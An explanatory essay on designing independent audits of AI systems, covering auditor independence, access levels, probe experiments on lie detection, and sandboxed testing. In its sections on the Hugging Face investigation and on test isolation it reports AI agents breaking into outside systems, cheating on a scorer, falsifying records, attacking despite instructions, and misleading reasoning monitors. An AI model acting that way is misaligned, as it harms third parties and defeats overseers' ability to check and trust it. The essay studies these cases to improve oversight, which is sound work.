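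Developers have had wide freedom over outside testing. "They kind of write their own rules," Brundage told Fortune (2026) in January, recalling his years at OpenAI. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is. Even under the Illinois law, the developer picks the auditor, so it could interview several candidates and choose whichever seems least demanding.

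Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to make it harder for companies to shop for a compliant auditor. If every auditor insisted on the same minimum access and publication rights, a company would gain less by shopping around. A board committee, rather than the managers whose work the auditor will examine, could also appoint the auditor. The contract should let a dismissed auditor explain the reasons for its dismissal to the board and to the next auditor.

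### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period, a required gap between jobs, both before someone audits a company they have worked for and before they work for a company they have audited. This addresses the temptation to excuse former colleagues or to please a future employer.

California weakened AB 1405's restrictions on auditors' employment before enacting the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, bans auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while they take part in its audit. It also bans audits by anyone with a relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

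Under the earlier version, an engineer who left a developer in May and joined its auditor in September could not have worked on that developer's audit until the following May. The final version would exclude the engineer only if the recent job could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. It would also allow someone to apply for a job with the company on the next working day after finishing its audit.

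The stricter rule has a serious drawback in a field this small, because it excludes people when their knowledge is most current. A contract can limit the loss by applying the ban to individuals, so that one recent recruit does not disqualify a whole firm. The recruit could still explain to colleagues how AI companies usually store their records, while other people decide what to examine and write the conclusions. For the lead auditor, who signs the report, a full 12 months in both directions seems worth the inconvenience.

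### The right to widen the inquiry

Auditors often find the most important problem while looking for something else. An auditor checking Fernhill's self-harm classifier might discover that an outside supplier can read every conversation. If the contract covers only the classifier, Fernhill could tell the auditor to leave this out of the report.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge, and to set their own measures instead of only validating tests that the company selected. OpenAI similarly describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods. This gives the teams control over methods, but not necessarily over scope. A team could be free to choose how to test one model for cyberattack skills but have no right to ask about another model that only employees use.

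The Illinois law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. This helps the auditor investigate signs that a company has broken the law's requirements, but gives the auditor weaker grounds for examining a danger that the company's framework omits. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a broader role. If new information invalidated an earlier conclusion, they would have to submit a supplementary report within seven days.

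A company cannot reasonably accept an inquiry with no limit on cost or subject. A workable clause would let the auditor follow any lead that could change the conclusion, and would reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for this. If the company refuses a request, the auditor should record the refusal and its effect in the report. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires verifiers to describe any material limit on scope, access or information.

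### Control over publication

A company has legitimate reasons to keep parts of an audit private. A full report might explain how to get round a filter or reveal an unfixed security weakness. But whoever can remove these passages can also remove an embarrassing conclusion, so it matters who decides what to remove and who can check those decisions.

Outside groups that tested an Anthropic model in 2025 could publish their findings independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the Act requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and to describe and justify what it removed. The developer makes the redactions itself. The state agency and attorney general receive the redacted version, and the Act does not expressly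 give them a right to demand the full report.

The federal bill would give the largest developers less control. A licensed verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording first. Officials could read the full text and challenge a redaction, and a Commerce Department under secretary would have 30 days to rule on the challenge. This design is better because someone outside the company can compare the published version with the original.

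In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a scheme for reporting incidents publicly, with third-party auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill", which he did not think was enough. A company can stop a voluntary practice just when it has something serious to report. A contract signed before anyone knows the findings gives more protection, as long as the auditor can enforce it.

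Fernhill could agree to terms of this kind without waiting for a law. It might have ten working days to correct factual errors, with its comments and the auditor's replies kept on file. The auditor would write the public summary and note any disagreements with Fernhill in it. Fernhill could remove only personal data and details that would help an attacker. The auditor would also keep the right to say publicly that it had resigned, or that the published version was misleading.

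### Licensing auditors and auditing them

A contract is of little use if the auditor is incompetent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards.

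Supporters of licensing expect it to create a profession that outsiders can trust. According to an August 2026 commentary in Fortune, insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and independent verification could give them one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses expert organisations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Experts could then update their tests without waiting for Congress.

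Citizen Portal reports that, at a hearing on AB 1405, which would create a register of auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and breed distrust. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive told the same hearing that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors.

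California's final laws partly address the Chamber's concerns by requiring the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 2028, a year before the register opens. Registration still mainly gives the public information about an auditor and a place to report misconduct, so a buyer should not treat it as proof of skill. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

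Licensing also raises the question of who is liable for an auditor's mistakes. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work. But the bill would protect even careless verifiers, whereas Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors that followed established best practice.

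The bill relies on the threat of verifiers losing their licences rather than on lawsuits. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults. It may also tempt them to list every possible fault as a precaution, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

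The lack of settled standards is a good reason not to treat a licence as a guarantee, but a supervisory body could still do useful work in the meantime. It could have a second team repeat a sample of each auditor's tests and publish the differences. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a fresh assessment for this purpose. Repeated tests would reveal careless work fairly quickly and help the supervisor learn which methods should become standards.

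## Settling what the auditor may see

A company can hire a good auditor and still show them too little to support a firm conclusion. Before work starts, the company and the auditor should list which systems the auditor can query, which records they can read and which staff they can interview. Each kind of access helps answer some questions but does little for others.

### What each kind of access can establish

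With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a system and sees only the outputs. That is enough to prove that a fault exists. If Fernhill's health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the conversation is the evidence. As with red teaming, failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence that none exists. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that no tester can sample more than a tiny part of what people might type. They also cite earlier work that found black-box methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

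A company can make black-box access more useful without giving auditors access to the model's internals. It can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. Auditors can test that version to learn what a person could obtain if the safeguards failed, and test the public version to see how well the safeguards work. The company can also show auditors the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer.

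METR (2026) had roughly this much access when it examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR described the assessment as preliminary, and much of its evidence came from Anthropic.

"Grey-box access" has two meanings. Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view inside the model. The auditor might see the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, or some of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The auditor might also be able to train the model further on chosen examples. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the records around the model: usage logs, standing instructions, document libraries and traces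 of the tools the model used. A company like Fernhill, which builds a product on someone else's model, typically has this second kind of access.

An auditor can train a model further to test whether its refusals disappear after a small change, and can read the logs to check whether Fernhill's filter was running on 3 March. Neither kind of access can replace the other, so a contract that promises "grey-box access" without listing what that includes could leave the auditor with the wrong kind.

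White-box access includes the weights. *AI Forensics* adds the training data, the settings, the saved copies from earlier stages of training and the process that produced them. An auditor with all of this can run new experiments on the model and look for the source of a behaviour in its training. But the weights contain no record of who approved a release or which warnings managers ignored, so the auditor still needs documents and interviews. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

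### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Auditors usually ask for deeper access, and companies usually resist. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much that access helps and whether more queries or computing power can replace it.

They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and produces an estimate or a verdict. At first the probe received only the model's final answer, then also the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and scored the probes on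 examples kept out of training.

| Audit task | Models under audit | Amount of data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer who returns the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Deeper access |
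| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | The hidden layer nearest the output |

#### Fairness

The first task concerned the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a recruitment tool gives one group an average score of 0.62 and another 0.50, the gap is 0.12. The researchers measured how far, on average, the probe's estimate was from the true gap. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries reduced this error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of deeper access is expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see.

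#### Manipulation

For the other two tasks the researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every lie scores above every honest reply. The auditor still has to choose the cut-off score for calling a reply a lie, and a lower cut-off catches more lies but also flags more honest replies. The share of replies labelled correctly depends on that cut-off, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that the probe labels 90 per cent of them correctly.

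In the manipulation task, an auditor asks for a model's response to one input and a dishonest developer returns its response to another. The substitute flips the prediction but leaves the model's apparent confidence about the same. When the probe saw only the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

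Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69 with every layer visible. The average includes probes trained on a single query per model, so a well-equipped auditor would do better. More data added little beyond about 100 queries per model.

#### Lies

The third task used real language models (versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench*, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

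When the probe had no access to hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised its AUROC by about 0.17, to 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The difference between 0.90 and 0.92 is small, and it did not hold for every model. On Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. A regulator that set its access rules after testing Gemma could therefore give too little access to someone auditing Mistral.

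The most worrying result for auditors is that the probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training, such as a model's false claim not to know something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For one type of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, at 0.49 and 0.47. Extra training data usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies without being told to.

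#### What the small classifiers leave open

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three hidden layers and were trained on artificial data. They are enough to show that outputs alone may contain no trace of manipulation, but not how many queries or layers an auditor would need for a chatbot that writes long answers, uses tools and has filters around it. An auditor in a real company also has no ready supply of labelled examples of fraud to train a probe on.

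The language models in the third task are closer to commercial systems, but that task covers only one kind of audit and uses benchmark transcripts. The experiment also tested access to hidden layers but not to weights, training data, documents or staff. Access to these can matter a great deal. In an earlier auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Better detection methods might also achieve more than these probes with the same access.

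The experiment supports choosing the auditor's access separately for each claim being audited. An auditor who wants to know whether a recruitment tool favours one group should negotiate hard for thousands of queries and can compromise on access to the tool's internals. If the auditor is worried that the company is showing a better-behaved system than the one it sells, extra queries may not help at all.

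### The Hugging Face investigation

Two outside examinations in 2026 show how access works at companies with a lot to protect. The first came after OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and how much OpenAI let them see. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

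They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the origins of the behaviour in training and the company's planned repairs, so the investigators could explain much of what happened in July but not judge whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent it from happening again.

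Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test.

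The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They also could not search the company's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Anyone who relies on records the company selected may miss relevant evidence.

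OpenAI later provided a larger set of transcripts from a simpler search. To check its coverage, the investigators took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. An auditor could run the same check with customer complaints or filter logs. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit, which is decent evidence that the original two days were too short.

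The investigators remained unsure about some of the evidence. Agents had falsified records in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators noticed were small and obvious. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

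### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The second examination lasted much longer and covered a broader question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and employee surveys, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

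METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, gave a multiple of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

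Outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who read it might have reached a different estimate.

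Deep access put METR in a position to disagree with Anthropic. The company showed METR a private version of its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI limited its investigators to a few questions but redacted little that mattered to the answers, apart from a few items that the report points out. Anthropic gave METR far more time and broader access, then withheld from the public much of what METR had learned. Readers can check more of the Hugging Face report because it quotes and counts so much raw evidence. Both companies could decide what to redact, so a promise of broad access is worth less to the public without firm terms on publication.

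### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need a quick way to tell a two-week test from a full investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and rely less on what it tells them.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness |
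|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
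| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

If a company leaves a dangerous internal model off the list it gives its auditor, an AAL-1 auditor who tests the listed models might never learn of it. An AAL-2 auditor might spot the omission in the company's computing records. A company that also falsified those records could still escape detection, because only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception. Auditors don't yet know how to provide that level of assurance.

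METR's ten-day test of Claude Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1 work. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research had the depth of AAL-2 on one subject, but would probably fall short of that level because it did not cover the company's risks as a whole.

These cases also give a rough idea of time and cost. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 27 person-weeks, or about $220,000 in labour at an assumed $8,000 per specialist per week. An AAL-2 audit would also have to cover security, management and several other risks, so it could easily cost a few times as much and take months. An AAL-1 audit can be far cheaper, since two specialists could complete a ten-day test for about $32,000 at the same rate.

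Computing can cost more than staff time. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of credits for AI analysis, which OpenAI supplied free. Their time on site was at most 18 person-days, or about $29,000 at the rate above. An auditor could hardly have attempted the same work without free credits, but accepting them means depending on the company for a large part of the budget. The contract should therefore fix the amount of computing in advance. For AAL-3 and AAL-4, any price would be a guess. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists and governments to fund research to make these levels feasible and affordable, and the leading companies to run early pilots.

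### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some safety information private, either because it would help malicious people or because it is commercially sensitive, as with details of computing and training. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* similarly attributes growing secrecy about data and model design to competition between AI companies.

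Research cited by Goyal and colleagues supports these worries. Outsiders used ordinary query access to work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation. Someone who copied the weights could do far more damage. Usage logs raise a separate problem because they contain messages from customers who never agreed to let an auditor read them.

But most of these dangers come from copying or publishing the material, and an auditor can often examine it without doing either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each let METR, an outside group, use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. Except as noted in the report, METR found that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions. A company that refuses any comparable access should therefore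 have to explain what makes its secrets different.

### Arrangements that protect secrets

The simplest protection is to keep sensitive material on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information there to only some members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has adopted a version of this for what it calls "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but can still require some redactions.

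Having auditors work on company equipment makes leaks less likely, but it may let the company see which files they open. A manager who saw an auditor searching for a particular incident could prepare answers before the interview. The contract should forbid the people under audit from looking at records of the auditors' activity, and let the auditors keep their working notes on their own machines once security staff have checked the notes for secrets.

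Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to show the auditor even on site. In the Hugging Face investigation, analysis agents made errors and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so an auditor who accepts such summaries should compare a random sample of them with the originals. If the company does not allow this comparison, the auditor should give the summaries no more weight than the company's own statements.

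A company can also offer one resource in place of another, such as more queries instead of access to hidden layers. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that this is a fair trade for a test of group differences but a poor one if the auditor suspects manipulation. Companies face a similar choice between giving a few evaluators deep access and giving many independent auditors less. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Six people inside a company can investigate questions that nobody outside can, but other researchers can repeat their work only if the company lets them in too.

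### What Fernhill's auditor needs

Fernhill can give its auditor white-box access to its self-harm classifier, but only black-box access to the developer's general-purpose model. To find out how many self-harm messages the classifier misses, the auditor mostly needs a large, varied set of messages that clinicians have labelled independently. The classifier's weights would add little to that measurement, although they might help explain why it misses certain phrases.

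Users' conversations need more protection. Fernhill could let a clinician on the audit team read a random sample on its premises after staff have removed names and contact details. The auditor should draw the sample, since Fernhill's staff might leave out the conversations that went badly.

The auditor can test the claim that the classifier checks every message without anyone reading a conversation. The auditor can give each message a random number as it arrives, then compare these numbers with those in the classifier's log. If a number is missing from the log, the classifier never checked that message, and the auditor can ask which version of the chatbot the message came from.

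## Testing the deployed system and stating the result

Testing can start once the contract sets out what the auditor may see. The order of the work matters because an early mistake, such as testing the wrong version, invalidates the work that follows. Auditors also have few agreed methods. An international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

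### Confirming the version

The auditor first confirms that the system under test is the one people use. The company provides a record of the model version, standing instructions, filter settings and tools, and the auditor compares it with the live product's settings. Records can be wrong, so the auditor also sends the same few hundred harmless messages to the test copy and to the public product. Generative systems often answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor compares rates, such as how often each version refuses, rather than individual answers. If the test copy refuses 36 of 300 messages and the public product refuses 12, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

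To test the public product, the auditor should use accounts bought as an ordinary customer would buy them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor whose account identifies them as an auditor may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

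The company might update the product during the audit, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on the last day.

### Isolating the test environment

Tests that let a model run code or use tools belong in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. Even a simple chatbot needs some separation, because a test message about suicide could set off a real alert at Fernhill and take staff away from someone who needs help.

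Several tests in 2026 did affect outsiders. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were told to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network and that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had noticed. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

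UK AISI had deliberately opened the connection to see what models could do with the resources of a human attacker. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs in late July. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to its Mythos 5 model. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than technical barriers.

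The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions and submitted a form on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe.

To prevent accidental connections, someone should try every route to the internet from inside the sandbox before the first run. Anthropic thinks that such checks, together with live monitoring, would have exposed its problem sooner. A deliberate connection needs a written reason and an approver. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring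 and reviewing how it designs tests.

Instructions alone are weak protection. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rerun of UK AISI's incident, with a section added to the model's notes telling it not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Putting the order in the main instructions might have worked better, but an auditor should not depend on that.

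Some testers worry that too much isolation makes results less useful. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, told Insurance Journal that tests must come as close as possible to the actual threat (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026). Irregular sells test environments, so it has a stake in this debate, but Lahav has a point. Auditors cannot see how a model would use the internet if it has no access. They can put copies of common websites inside the sandbox, although a model may recognise them as copies.

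A person should also solve each task using only permitted methods before a model attempts it. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged the model to look for prohibited ones.

### Choosing tests and bringing out the system's full ability

Each test should start from a threat description. This is a sentence or two about who could cause or suffer harm, what they would do with the system and what else they would have available. One for Fernhill might read: "A teenager using the phone app hints at suicide over several messages but never uses the word." The auditor then knows to test whole conversations, include slang and use the app as well as the website.

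The description also suggests which type of test to use. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists red teaming, uplift studies and tests of agents, along with automated tests that show red teams where to look. If the worry is that a novice could use a chatbot to make a weapon, an uplift study fits best, with a comparison group that has only existing tools such as a search engine.

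Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues made as many as 16 additions to Mythos 5's notes, each suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the additions accumulated, the model more often said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run they observed.

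Threat descriptions can leave out important situations. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release tests had not predicted the July incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The auditor should therefore set aside some time to test unusual combinations of conditions that nobody has described.

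A system may also do poorly because the test conditions limited it. To find out what it can do, the auditor has to give it suitable tools, enough time, well-written instructions and several attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether they would attack outsiders. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reasons it gave in its written reasoning were practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would do, so it might have gone further in an easier setting. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, and the researchers think longer tests might have produced more attacks.

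### Testing with safeguards on and off

If the company can arrange it, the auditor should run the same tests with each safeguard on and off. Suppose clinicians write 1,000 messages that indicate a risk of self-harm. The chatbot mentions a helpline in 800 of its replies with Fernhill's classifier off, and in 970 with it on. The classifier has corrected 170 of the 200 failures, or 85 per cent.

Most of the 970 replies depend on the general-purpose model, which its developer can change without asking Fernhill. If the auditor had only the second figure, Fernhill might credit its own classifier with all 970.

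Different safeguards can also give very different results on the same behaviour. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the first three incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. Classifiers that screen autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. These were Anthropic's own tests on incidents it already knew about, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of incident.

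Tests with safeguards off need the strictest isolation. Anthropic and UK AISI both switched off the cyber safeguards in the tests that went wrong, so the rates from those runs do not apply to the products the public uses.

### Repeating the company's tests and grading the answers

Companies usually have their own test results, and an auditor rarely has time to repeat every test. Repeating a random sample can still reveal a lot, as long as the auditor draws it. If a company has misreported one test in ten, the chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one misreported test is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With a sample of 30, it is about 96 per cent. The auditor should also repeat any test that an important claim depends on. If a repeated test gives a different result, the cause may be chance or a change of version, so the company should have an opportunity to explain it.

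An auditor should also check a company's searches of its own records. Anthropic's first review was large and, as far as anyone can tell, done in good faith, but it missed a group of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and identified a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

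Grading can introduce further errors. The auditor should write the marking rules before seeing any answers and have two people independently grade a sample. An AI grader may be the only practical choice for thousands of answers, but someone has to measure how many failures it misses. Anthropic's monitor was misled, which is a good reason to have some graders judge only what a model did, without seeing its explanation.

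### How much a clean result allows

Suppose the auditor runs *n* tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean result is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

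*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That still allows 2,000 failures in 2 million similar requests.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in 2 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. The 95 per cent means that, over many audits, the true rate would exceed a bound calculated this way no more than about one time in 20. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

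Imperfect grading also raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of failures, the auditor has to divide the bound by 0.8. For the 3,000 clean tests, the bound becomes 0.125 per cent, or up to 2,500 failures in 2 million requests.

The tests must also be independent. If the auditor makes 3,000 messages by changing a few words in 60 originals, the system may treat all versions of an original alike. In the worst case, the auditor has effectively run only 60 tests, and the bound is about 5 per cent.

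The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the system will receive. This can be roughly true of ordinary users, but attackers look for a wording that works, then reuse it and share it with others. A prompt that makes up one in a million ordinary requests could therefore make up all of an attacker's.

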